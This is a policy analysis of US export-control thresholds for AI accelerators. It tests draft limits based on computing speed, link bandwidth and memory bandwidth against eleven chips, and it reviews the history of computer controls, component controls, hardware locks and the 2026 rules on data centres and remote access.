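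The limit works best for the method in the first row, which was also the most common way to train large models when BIS wrote its 2022 rule. It still covers the training of large dense models and the parts of MoE training that split single matrices. For the last row, a threshold on memory bandwidth works better, as the H20 shows.

Link bandwidth distinguishes kinds of chips more reliably than it ranks them. Any threshold between the 64 GB/s of Nvidia's RTX 4090 and the 400 GB/s of the slowest links in the ratio table would separate gaming cards from the accelerators in that table. Unless the threshold were very low, it would also exempt from controls data-centre cards with few links, such as Nvidia's A40. A buyer could still use those cards, or gaming cards, to run models small enough for one chip.

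## Writing a better limit at the level of the chip

Link bandwidth alone is a poor guide to what a chip can do, so a drafter can combine it with computing speed and memory bandwidth. The control can cover chips that reach all of the thresholds or any one of them, or it can merge the figures into a single score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a manual for exporters of supercomputers, lists four requirements for such a rating. It must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and able to produce one number for each computer. A chip control doesn't need a single number, since 3A090 already uses two, but the other three requirements are still a good test.

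The table lists eleven products on which to try each draft. Links follow the January 2026 definition, and all figures are rounded peak rates.

| Product | TPP | Links, GB/s | DRAM bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 664 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 464 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 528 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1,028 | 4,800 |
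| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 2,056 | 8,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 40,000 | 1,203 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 884 | 3,200 |
| Switch chip (Broadcom, 51.2 Tb/s) | Near zero | 12,800 | None |
| Server processor | About 1,000 | 1,024 | 576 |
| Gaming card (Nvidia RTX 4090) | 5,300 | 64 | 1,008 |

The server processor has 128 cores, 128 lanes of PCI Express 5.0 and twelve channels of DDR5 memory, roughly the specification of AMD's EPYC 9755.

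A perfect draft here covers the first eight products and none of the last three. Which products to cover is a policy choice, and the H20 is the disputed case because the US government first stopped its export and then signalled a reversal. A drafter who would allow H20 exports should count leaving it out as a success.

### Computing speed alone

BIS has used this form since November 2023. The upper tier of the current entry amounts to:

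> An IC with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

An exporter can use a chip's datasheet to check whether the rule covers it. The rule covers the A800 and H800 no matter how slow their links are, and it also covers the RTX 4090. It misses the H20, whose strength is memory. CSET, which classified more than 100 chips under the rule, notes that it covers high-end gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips as well as those needed to train the most advanced models.

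According to CSET, officials and compliance lawyers decide whether a chip is meant for data centres by looking at its advertising and at features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket. Links can therefore still affect a chip's classification, although the entry does not define them or set a threshold for them.

### Computing speed and links, both required

> An IC with a TPP of 4,800 or more and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more.

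This is the 2022 test with the 2026 definition. Regulators don't need to consider how a chip is marketed, because the gaming card doesn't meet the condition on links, and the switch and the server processor don't meet the condition on computing speed. The weakness is that a manufacturer can avoid the limit by designing a chip that misses just one of the two conditions, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800.

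Much of that weakness came from BIS setting the threshold at 600 GB/s. At 200 GB/s, the H800 could have kept only one 50 GB/s NVLink connection, because PCI Express already takes up 128 GB/s. Its link to the next GPU would then have been slower than an ordinary network card. The lower threshold would have covered both the A800 and the H800 and still left out the RTX 4090. But it would also have left out data-centre cards without fast links, such as Nvidia's L40S, which has a TPP of about 5,800 and only a PCI Express port.

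An interconnect limit is harder to verify than a limit on computing speed, because a laboratory has to establish which lanes are permanently off. Computer controls had the same problem with machines that a buyer could upgrade. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, described a proposal to rate each computer by the performance the buyer could reach after filling its empty processor slots. Critics replied that nobody could apply this consistently, and that buyers could link computers together anyway. Under the 2006 guide, by contrast, the exporter rated a machine as shipped if only the manufacturer could speed it up, and recalculated after any upgrade. That works when the manufacturer reports the upgrade and inspectors can still reach the machine. For chips going to a buyer whom officials distrust, rating the highest attainable speed is safer, though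 it would lead to some arguments over firmware.

### Either one sufficient

> An IC with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more.

Under this wording, slowing the links no longer exempts a fast chip, so all eight accelerators are covered. The wording also covers the switch, the server processor and the gaming card. BIS has used this structure only in 3A991.p, where the consequences are slight. The GAIN AI bill in the House also lists its thresholds as alternatives.

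Raising the link threshold to 1,100 GB/s, the figure in Intel's 2025 letter, releases the server processor but also the H20. The two products are only 4 GB/s apart, so no link threshold can sensibly separate them. A small computing requirement does it easily:

> An IC with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more.

This limit covers the H20 but not the server processor or the switch. It uses link bandwidth where the current entry uses performance density. Nvidia could respond with an H20 whose links total 599 GB/s, which would generate text for one user almost as well as before because that task depends on memory.

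### Memory bandwidth, alone or with links

> An IC with a total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more.

The 2025 letters contained this threshold, and the Institute for Progress has argued for a memory test. The threshold sorts all eleven products correctly. Intel's letter also covered chips whose memory and link bandwidth total at least 1,700 GB/s. That includes the switch, which has no DRAM but has 12,800 GB/s of link bandwidth. The server processor's total is 1,600 GB/s, just 100 GB/s below the limit.

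Memory is easier to verify than links. A laboratory can measure it on a single chip, without connecting a second one, and the number of memory stacks in a package doesn't change after sale. The memory's clock speed can change, so if a manufacturer meets a limit by slowing the memory in firmware, the change could be reversed after sale, as it could with disabled lanes.

Used alone, this form does not limit arithmetic. It also misses accelerators that hold a model in SRAM, fast memory on the processor die, as Groq's first chips did. And it will soon cover gaming cards. The RTX 4090 has 1,008 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and its successor, the RTX 5090, has 1,792 GB/s. Nvidia's RTX 5090 D V2, a version for China, has a 384-bit memory interface running at 28 Gb/s per pin. That gives it 1,344 GB/s, 4 per cent below the threshold in Intel's letter.

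The January 2026 licensing policy already sets a ceiling on memory as well as TPP. Morgan Lewis notes that the White House applied the same thresholds to a 25 per cent tariff announced on 14 January, with exemptions for chips that stay in US data centres and for several other domestic uses.

### All data that leaves the package

> An IC whose package exchanges 600 GB/s or more with anything outside it, over electrical, optical or any other connections.

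A drafter worried about optical chiplets might start here, because this wording settles whether the fibres count. Taken literally, it has a perverse result. A gaming card keeps its memory outside the package, so the RTX 4090's figure is 64 plus 1,008, or 1,072 GB/s, and the entry covers it. The A800 has its memory inside the package, scores 464, and goes free. The wording therefore needs another clause:

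> This figure excludes bandwidth to DRAM that the exporter has included in 'total DRAM bandwidth'.

With that correction, the RTX 4090's figure falls back to 64. The draft still misses the A800 and H800 and covers the switch and the server processor, because it has no computing test. A laboratory can count the lanes and fibres at the package boundary, but disabled ones pose the usual difficulty.

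A density test doesn't fix this. Dividing link bandwidth by die area gives about 0.56 GB/s per square millimetre for the A800, 0.65 for the H800, 0.80 for the A100 and 1.26 for the H200. A switch on an 800-square-millimetre die would have a density of 16. The server processor, with roughly 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, has a density of about 0.7, so any threshold low enough to cover the H800 also covers the server processor. The package boundary definition is worth keeping as a way to count links, within an entry that also tests computing speed.

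### One score for computing and links

US regulators have weighted computing speed by link speed before. From August 1991 to April 2006, they rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under the rules in force around 2000, an exporter calculated CTP in three steps.

1. Find the rate *R* at which each processor works, in millions of operations per second.
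2. Multiply it by a factor for word length, *L* = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96), to get the processor's theoretical performance, *TP*. A 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit one counts two-thirds, and an 8-bit one about 0.42.
3. Put the processors in order from fastest to slowest and add them up, discounting all but the first:

**CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ**

Processors that shared memory had a coefficient *C* of 0.75. For processors that exchanged data over links, the coefficient depended on the speed of those links:

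**C = w × min(S ÷ 20, 1)**

Here *S* is the combined data rate of all the channels connected to that processor, in megabytes per second. The weight *w* was 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd processors, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th, and 0.30 beyond that. The link factor did not apply to the 2nd to 12th processors if each was faster than 50 MTOPS.

Take 64 processors of 100 MTOPS each, or 6,400 before any discount.

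| Links per processor | CTP |
|---|---|
| 5 MB/s | 1,780 |
| 20 MB/s | 4,345 |
| 2,000 MB/s | 4,345 |

Slow links cut the MTOPS rating by more than half, but link speed beyond 20 megabytes per second made no difference. A single gigabit Ethernet port carries 125 megabytes per second in each direction, so by 2000 the link factor was 1 for almost any serious machine. This probably explains why GAO wrote that year that MTOPS took no account of interconnection methods, although the formula contained a term for them.

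The formula also did not cover computers joined by an ordinary local network, so buyers could build a cluster from machines that needed no licence. GAO cited clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the licensing threshold for China and Russia was 28,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives other reasons for dropping CTP. The formula rated cheap systems built from mass-market processors as highly as vector supercomputers, which are special-order machines that apply each instruction to long rows of numbers. BIS considered the vector machines far more important for national security. CTP also counted short-word operations, which by then every desktop processor could do for multimedia, and so overstated scientific performance by as much as a factor of two. It had also become hard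 to calculate because, according to the guide, some calculations required secret design details, and even then experts had trouble agreeing on the answer.

Since 1999, officials had considered alternatives that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected all the alternatives because they raised problems of definition or required even more of the manufacturers' confidential data. This history is weaker evidence against a weighted score than it first appears, because counting links was not what made CTP fail. Nobody raised the constant in its link term, and the objections to a better term were about definitions and confidential data. The objection about confidential data has lost much of its force because manufacturers now publish link and memory bandwidth on their product pages. The objection about definitions has not, even though the 2026 rule defines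 both.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only floating-point arithmetic of 64 bits or more and multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Processors joined by a proprietary high-performance network all count toward one total, while those joined by standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand do not. In the guide's examples, a cluster of servers with 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron processors on Ethernet had an APP of 0.00624 weighted teraflops, however many servers it contained, because only one four-processor server counted. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed, on Cray's own network, had an APP of 6.39 weighted teraflops. Categories of network can become outdated just as numerical limits can, and InfiniBand now joins some of the largest AI clusters. The choice of which arithmetic to count can also become outdated. BIS stopped counting arithmetic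 of fewer than 64 bits in 2006 because it inflated the ratings of ordinary computers, and began counting it again in 2022 because AI relies on it.

A modern version could be:

> An IC is covered if its TPP, multiplied by the smaller of 1 and (interconnect bandwidth ÷ 600 GB/s), is 2,000 or more.

The A100 scores 4,992, the A800 about 3,860, the H800 about 13,900 and the H20 2,368. The server processor scores about 1,000, the RTX 4090 about 570, and the switch close to zero. Reducing link bandwidth lowers the score gradually, so the H800 would have escaped the limit only with total link bandwidth below 76 GB/s, which is less than its PCI Express port provides.

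The score assumes that a chip with half the links is half as useful. This is roughly true for tensor parallelism and false for most other work, as DeepSeek's training of V3 on H800s suggests. The score also ignores memory, so a chip with a TPP of 1,999 and the memory of a B300 would not be restricted. And an exporter has to prove two figures instead of one, including the one that is harder to prove.

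### Trying the drafts on eleven products

The results depend as much on the thresholds as on the form of the limit. The last column gives the most capable chip that each draft would leave uncontrolled. That chip matters more than existing products once manufacturers can design new chips to fit the rule.

| Draft | Accelerators missed | Other products covered | Most capable chip left free |
|---|---|---|---|
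| Computing speed (3A090 today) | H20 | Gaming card | TPP of 2,399 on a large die, with any links and memory |
| TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 | A800, H800, H20 | None | Any TPP and memory, with links of 599 |
| TPP of 4,800 or links of 600 | None | Switch, server processor, gaming card | TPP of 4,799 and links of 599, with any memory |
| TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with links of 600 | None | Gaming card | TPP of 4,799 and links of 599, with any memory |
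| Memory of 1,400 | None | None | Any TPP and links, with memory of 1,399 |
| Memory, links or their sum (Intel's letter) | None | Switch | Any TPP, with memory of 1,399 and links of 300 |
| Data leaving the package, 600, without DRAM | A800, H800 | Switch, server processor | Any TPP and memory, with links of 599 |
| Combined score of 2,000 | None | None | TPP of 1,999, with any links and memory |

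Two drafts make no mistakes on the products in the table, but neither result means much. The combined score's threshold of 2,000 was chosen here with those products in view, and the government had the H20 in view when it wrote the 2025 letters. Two products outside the table give a fairer test. The RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700 and 128 GB/s of links. Its combined score is about 1,430, below the threshold, but the memory limit covers it. Neither draft covers the L40S data-centre card, which falls only under the computing test.

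The gaps between products are a better guide to how reliable a threshold can be. In 1997, according to GAO, a group of officials, company representatives and academics found that the performance of real computers differed from their MTOPS rating by up to a factor of two. If the gap between two products is narrower than that, a threshold separates them by accident. The B300 computes 60 times as fast as the server processor. The RTX 4090 and the A100 differ by a factor of two in memory bandwidth, but the RTX 5090 has closed most of that gap. The server processor's links are half as fast as the B300's and faster than those of the A800 and H800.

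On these figures, the most robust draft keeps today's computing thresholds and adds a memory threshold of 1,400 GB/s for data-centre chips only. It covers all eight accelerators. The RTX 4090 stays in the entry with its licence exception, and the RTX 5090's faster memory does not change its treatment. The best chip left uncontrolled would have a TPP of 2,399 and about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth. Links could then remain among the figures that applicants report, as under the January 2026 rule.

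### Why manufacturers design just below the line

A chip just below a threshold is practically the same as one just above it, but an exporter can ship only the first freely. Turning off links or processing units on an existing die costs little, and the sales can be large, as they were for the H20, whose TPP is 1.3 per cent below the threshold of 2,400. Any competent company will design chips to fall just below a threshold, which is lawful, as CSET notes of Nvidia's earlier chips for China.

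Drafters can't stop chipmakers from designing chips that fit just under a limit, but they can choose how useful those chips are to buyers. They can work out the best chip the proposed limit would allow, estimate how it would perform on the workloads of concern, and lower the limit until that chip is no longer worth buying.

Regulators can also write the rule so that making a special version for export brings no advantage, as the January 2026 policy does by limiting eligibility to chips already on sale in the United States. They can also use open wording, such as the 2025 letter's "any other circuits achieving" the H20's bandwidth. This deters imitation, but an exporter can't tell from it how much slower a chip has to be.

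### Keeping the number current

The bandwidth of Nvidia's links between accelerators tripled from 2020 to 2024, reaching 1,800 GB/s. Nvidia specifies 3,600 GB/s for its Rubin generation, a sixfold rise in six years, or about 35 per cent a year. Bandwidth in ordinary servers is also rising. A processor with 128 PCI Express lanes has 512 GB/s under version 4.0 of the standard, 1,024 under 5.0 and 2,048 under 6.0.

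The harm done by an outdated link threshold depends on how the rule is written. If the rule covers only chips that also reach a computing threshold, it gradually becomes a test of computing speed, because every new accelerator meets the link threshold. This does little harm. If meeting the link threshold is enough, the rule comes to cover server processors too.

Regulators repeatedly raised the CTP threshold to keep up with a fast-moving market. In January 1996, companies could send computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without a licence. In August 2000, the limit for all buyers in those countries became 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, wrote that figure into the regulations in October with *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). By January 2002 the limit was 85,000, and the President announced a rise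 to 190,000, about 27 times the 1996 figure for civilian buyers, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The separate level in the control list stayed at 28,000 until December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Revisions continued after the formula changed from CTP to APP. Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* describes a later increase in the APP threshold, with a report to Congress in June 2016.

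Officials set the 28,000 threshold slightly above the 26,000 they expected from eight-processor computers in early 2001. The law required the President to report on every militarily significant use of computers at the new level. GAO found that his August 2000 report discussed 22 uses, while a government-sponsored study listed 172. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found the justification incomplete. A threshold that follows the market this way stays enforceable, but after a few increases it no longer corresponds to any military concern.

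Fixed numbers also go out of date when regulators update one provision and overlook related ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that it had raised the main computer threshold several times while a related figure of 500 MTOPS, in a provision on processing times, "was repeatedly overlooked". It did not remove the last references to CTP until November 2007 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007). The 2026 ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth already appear in both the licensing policy and the tariff, so a change to one should prompt a check of the other.

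An indexed threshold changes without a new rule. GAO described a plan from Sandia National Laboratory under which the Secretary of Commerce would identify every six months which US microprocessors had gone into mass production and set the licensing level at a multiple of their performance. Other experts proposed tying the level to a rank on the Top 500, the public list of the fastest supercomputers. Critics doubted the sales data, and one official objected that such an index had nothing to do with national security.

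That last objection is the serious one, and it applies to AI chips. Suppose the link threshold were one-third of the speed of the fastest accelerator on general sale, counting only links between accelerators. It would have been 200 GB/s in 2020, 600 GB/s in 2024 and 1,200 GB/s with Rubin. The H200, at 900 GB/s, would have fallen below the threshold when Rubin arrived, although it trains and serves models as well as before. Nvidia's products would also have determined the threshold for AMD. An index makes sense if the aim is to keep a buyer a fixed distance behind the leading products. If the aim is to deny a particular capability, the threshold should change only when the computing needed for that capability changes, for example because of better software, and it should then usually fall.

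A threshold can also be set relative to what the buyer could get elsewhere. BIS took this into account in 2006, when it set the APP level at 0.75 weighted teraflops partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already on the Top 500 list. The equivalent today would be a threshold near the level of Huawei's 910C. But a country that can make a chip may not be able to make enough of them, so a drafter would need production figures as well as a datasheet.

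Some limits do not depend on a chip's speed. GAO reported a proposal to count processors, which would not have needed amending as chips got faster, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. The Institute for Progress's alternative proposal, to restrict every data-centre chip packaged with controlled types of HBM, also sets no speed threshold and is easier to define, since the control list already describes those types. It would not cover a chip that uses ordinary graphics memory or SRAM.

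For the remaining numbers, a fixed threshold with a published reason and a review date seems the best compromise. Exporters can plan around it, and officials have to explain each change. BIS could announce steps in advance, as it did for its transistor limits. Each step should depend on the capability the limit is meant to deny, because a schedule copied from the growth of link speeds would still index the limit to those speeds, with less frequent updates.

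### Objections from industry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or hold back lawful exports to be safe. Another counted the affected products, software and technologies in the tens of millions. BIS rejected the first description but still simplified the calculations in 3A090. The objection about complexity also applies to the drafts above, because every added figure raises questions about what to count, and interconnect bandwidth raises more of them than TPP or memory does.

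A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about an uneven playing field and would keep the controls as focused as possible. Neither side offered figures. The argument is strongest for mass-market products such as server processors and gaming cards, where many suppliers compete. That is a good reason to count the products a limit wrongly covers as carefully as those it wrongly misses.

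Companies also asked for earlier consultation and more time before rules take effect. BIS answered that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components, and it allowed 30 days for most of the 2023 changes. This argument is convincing for a rule that closes a gap, since sales can continue until the rule takes effect. It is much weaker for a change of definition or a scheduled increase in a threshold, because advance notice of these gives nobody a reason to stockpile. After the 2022 rule, BIS worked with its technical advisory committees, which include industry members, on new parameters for 3A090.

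Finally, some engineers would rather measure a chip's performance than calculate it from the datasheet. The advisory committee behind the 2006 guide also considered this approach. In a paper of May 2000, it found that results on Linpack, the test behind the Top 500 list, changed with the operating system, which the exporter might not know. Company representatives told GAO that the industry would never agree on a benchmark and that designers would find ways around any that the government chose. AI software changes results far more than an operating system does, and a buyer can install better software after delivery. Benchmarks can help officials choose a threshold, but the threshold is better written in terms of the hardware.

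## Controls on components, clusters and data centres

Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators, so a regulator could restrict the parts that connect them, limit how many can work together, or control the data centres that house them and the customers who use those data centres, instead of slowing the links on each chip. BIS has written one rule on supercomputers, in 2022, and one on data centres, in November 2026. In 2023 it asked the public how to stop buyers from combining controlled chips in large numbers. It has done little to restrict the connecting parts.

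### Optical parts, switch chips and link designs

The US control list has no entry written for the parts that connect AI accelerators. Exporters have to classify them under older entries, most of which cover telecommunications or general electronics. The table lists the entries most likely to apply, though an exporter still has to classify the actual product.

| Part | Entry | How far the entry reaches |
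|---|---|---|
| Pluggable optical module | 5A991, telecommunications equipment | Anti-terrorism controls only |
| Optical chiplet | 3A991.p, chips with 150 GB/s or more of links | Anti-terrorism controls only |
| Optical modulator | 3A001.i, fast electro-optic modulators | Stricter, but only for modulators designed for analogue signals |
| Laser | 6A005 | Single-mode semiconductor lasers above 1.5 watts at wavelengths up to 1,510 nanometres; lasers for optical engines give a few tenths of a watt |
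| Switch chip | 3A991.p, or an encryption entry | Anti-terrorism controls in the first case |
| Link design | 3E001, technology for controlled chips | Applies if the design helps someone develop a 3A090 chip |

Exporters can therefore normally send most of these parts to China without a licence. Whether a stricter control would hurt Chinese buyers depends on who else makes the part.

Export controls on optical modules would hurt China very little. The market research firm LightCounting ranked the Chinese company Innolight first among module makers for 2023 and placed seven Chinese companies in the top ten. US cloud companies also buy from Chinese makers. Many modules contain signal-processing chips from Marvell or Broadcom, which the United States could restrict. But linear pluggable modules do not contain these chips, and SemiAnalysis believes Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses such modules.

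Lasers are a better candidate for control. The main makers of high-power lasers for optical engines include Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Sumitomo Electric in Japan, while Chinese suppliers such as Yuanjie entered the market later. A control would need Japan's cooperation and a power threshold that exempts ordinary telecoms equipment. It would also risk retaliation from China, which since February 2025 has required export licences for indium phosphide, the material on which most data-centre lasers are built.

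Among these components, US companies are strongest in switch chips. Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco sell the fastest ones. Huawei designs its own, and the Chinese company Centec sells slower chips. A buyer can still build a cluster with slower switches, but it is more expensive. For example, a buyer might want to connect 8,192 accelerators at 400 Gb/s each, with no bottleneck between them. Switch chips of 51.2 Tb/s have 128 ports at that speed, so the buyer needs 192 chips in two layers. Chips of 12.8 Tb/s have only 32 ports, so the buyer needs 1,280 chips in three layers. The extra layer adds delay and power consumption, but the network carries the same traffic.

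The November 2026 rule may restrict Chinese switch chips more than any entry in the table, although BIS wrote the relevant part with AI processors in mind. That part tightens the presumption that a large advanced chip is a controlled data-centre processor, and a fast switch die is large enough for the presumption to apply. According to Morrison Foerster, factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Holland & Knight says that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or two groups of mostly allied countries can become authorised, which excludes Israeli companies as well as Chinese ones. A Chinese designer would therefore find it hard to have a leading switch chip made abroad.

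Link designs are harder to restrict. Since May 2025, Nvidia has offered other chip companies a licence to build NVLink into their processors. A US company would already need BIS's permission to license such a design to a Chinese firm for a chip above the 3A090 thresholds, so a new control would matter only for weaker chips and for switches. The regulations do not cover published information, which includes open standards such as UCIe. Huawei said in September 2025 that it would publish the specification of its Unified Bus.

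Under any component control, exporters would have to find out what a generic part is for, since the same module can connect servers in an AI cluster or in a bank. Inspectors would have to trace small items in modest quantities, such as the 192 switch chips in the example, which would fit in a few cartons.

### Locking chips into small groups

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of 3A090 chips to train the most capable models. A chip with such a limit built in might then not need a licence. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the research organisation RAND addressed this question in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024).

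One of the two proposals is the "fixed set", a lock that a manufacturer could build. Chips in the same set exchange data at full speed, but their links to any other chip are slow.

1. It stores a secret key in each chip and decides which chips form a set, for example 256 in neighbouring racks.
2. It gives each chip a digitally signed list of the other members.
3. When a link starts up, the chips at both ends use their keys to prove their identity.
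4. The link runs at full speed if both chips are on the list. Otherwise the chip holds it to a low rate.

The lock has to cover PCI Express as well as NVLink, because a chip's traffic to the data-centre network goes through the PCI Express port. The chip also receives its programs and training data through that port, so the designer has to tell the two kinds of traffic apart or accept slower loading.

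The low rate would have to be very low to slow training across sets. At 1 GB/s per chip, a set of 256 could send out an update to a model with 10 billion parameters, or 20 GB, in less than a tenth of a second, which would not hinder developers who synchronise groups of chips only occasionally. Stretching the exchange to ten minutes would require a limit of about 130 kilobytes per second per chip. A GPU writing 14,000 tokens a second, the highest rate in the rack tests described earlier, produces only about 56 kilobytes of text a second. A lock of this kind could therefore permit text inference while making it slow to train one model across several sets. Inference on images and video needs far more data and would be slowed.

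RAND's other proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence that the owner has to renew. This doesn't limit links. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a separate security processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator, that checks what the accelerator does against rules that can be updated. One of the rules could limit cluster size.

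The main security objection is that the buyer owns the chip and has unlimited time to attack it. Extracting the key from one chip may help only with that chip, but a flaw in the firmware could unlock every chip of the same design. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made a related criticism of the 2022 link limit, arguing that manufacturers could sell chips with "configurable" speeds that buyers adjust later. A fixed set would be safer than a simple speed setting because it relies on keys, but it still depends on the firmware that checks them.

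Nvidia objects to such controls in principle. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches or back doors into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. A chip with the fixed set would go on working, unlike one disabled by a kill switch, but the set would give attackers another target. Buyers are also wary. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied building.

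There are also practical drawbacks. A lock in the silicon can't be introduced until a new chip is designed. When a chip fails, the manufacturer has to sign a new list for its set, and a cloud company can't freely rearrange its chips for different customers. A fixed set size also becomes outdated as chips become more powerful. A set of 256 H100s has a combined TPP of about 4 million, while 256 B300s have more than 15 million.

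The exporter would mostly have to record which chips are in which set and what happened to the failed ones. A laboratory could connect two chips from different sets and measure the data rate, which is simpler than proving that a lane is permanently disabled, but this test couldn't show that nobody will ever break the lock. BIS has issued several chip rules since 2023 without creating the exemption it asked about.

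### Supercomputers, measured by volume

The 2022 rule already limits clusters by requiring a licence for many chips and computers if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS later extended this to other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement covers chips in 3A991, so a switch chip or an optical chiplet that could otherwise go to China without a licence needs one if it is bound for a supercomputer there.

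The definition counts only 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic performed within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), the volume of 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so 2,985 of them reach the 32-bit threshold of 200 petaflops. With one eight-GPU server in each rack, the 400 racks would hold 3,200 H100s, enough to meet the threshold.

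The volume test therefore seldom helps a buyer who puts everything in one hall, but it does help one who uses several buildings. Four halls with 2,900 H100s each would hold 11,600 GPUs, and none would reach 200 petaflops. If fibre connects the halls, their GPUs can work on one model, but no space of 41,600 cubic feet contains enough computing to meet the definition. A volume limit made more sense when fast links were so short that a supercomputer had to fit in one room.

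The definition's choice of arithmetic is a bigger problem for AI. The H20 performs 74 trillion 32-bit operations a second, slightly more than the H100, but the H100 is nearly seven times as fast at the 16-bit arithmetic used in training. The definition therefore allows more H100s than H20s in the same space. It would not count an accelerator that computed only with 16-bit or shorter numbers.

To comply, an exporter has to know the buyer's floor plan and what other computers are already there. An inspector could check both with a tape measure and an equipment list, but would need access to the building. In China, that requires the government's cooperation, and the buyer can move racks after the visit.

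### Renting chips abroad

Neither the chip thresholds nor the supercomputer rule clearly covered a Chinese company that rented computing in another country. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented these chips in a Norwegian data centre belonging to the British company Nscale. The subsidiary provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

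The November 2026 rule closes most of this gap. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to send 3A090 processors, or computers containing them, to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will give covered customers access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Covered customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

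Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GPU in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 301 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 201 |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equals about 750 H100s or H200s. A customer could rent four GB200 racks, which total 11.5 million TPP, but a fifth would put the provider over the threshold. The 2,000 B200s in Norway total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold.

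TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental doesn't matter, although BIS writes of a "significant volume of computing power". Renting 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, while renting 700 for a year doesn't, even though it provides more than 300 times as much computing.

The H20 seems to fall outside the rule, which covers processors in 3A090, because its TPP is just too low for that entry. A Chinese company could then rent any number of H20s abroad unless BIS stopped it by letter, which the rule allows.

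It is less clear whether the customers in one data centre count together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s there, their combined total processing performance is about 12.6 million, but each company has only half of that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the count as the access that covered companies receive, in the plural, whereas BIS's own summary refers to access for "an entity", so a cautious provider will add its customers' totals together.

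### What makes data centres "linked"

A provider could try to stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several sites, so BIS also counts computing power across "linked data centers". Operators have other reasons for using several sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that the largest AI clusters are outgrowing single sites, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join sites in different regions.

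According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", including through digital links. This definition specifies no minimum bandwidth, maximum distance or type of cable.

Suppose a provider gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two sites, and the customer trains one model on all 800. The sites probably count as linked because they share a workload, which gives a total processing performance of about 12.6 million. They would probably still count as linked if the two groups synchronised rarely and needed only a slow connection, an arrangement that a bandwidth threshold would not cover. Two sites with a very fast connection might not count as linked if each runs its own work and keeps its own data.

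The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether linked sites must do all three things or only one. If all three are required, an operator could avoid the definition by not replicating data between sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes linked sites as sharing computing resources "or workloads", which suggests that one is enough. In that case, most regions of ordinary cloud companies would count as linked, because these companies routinely balance work and copy data between sites.

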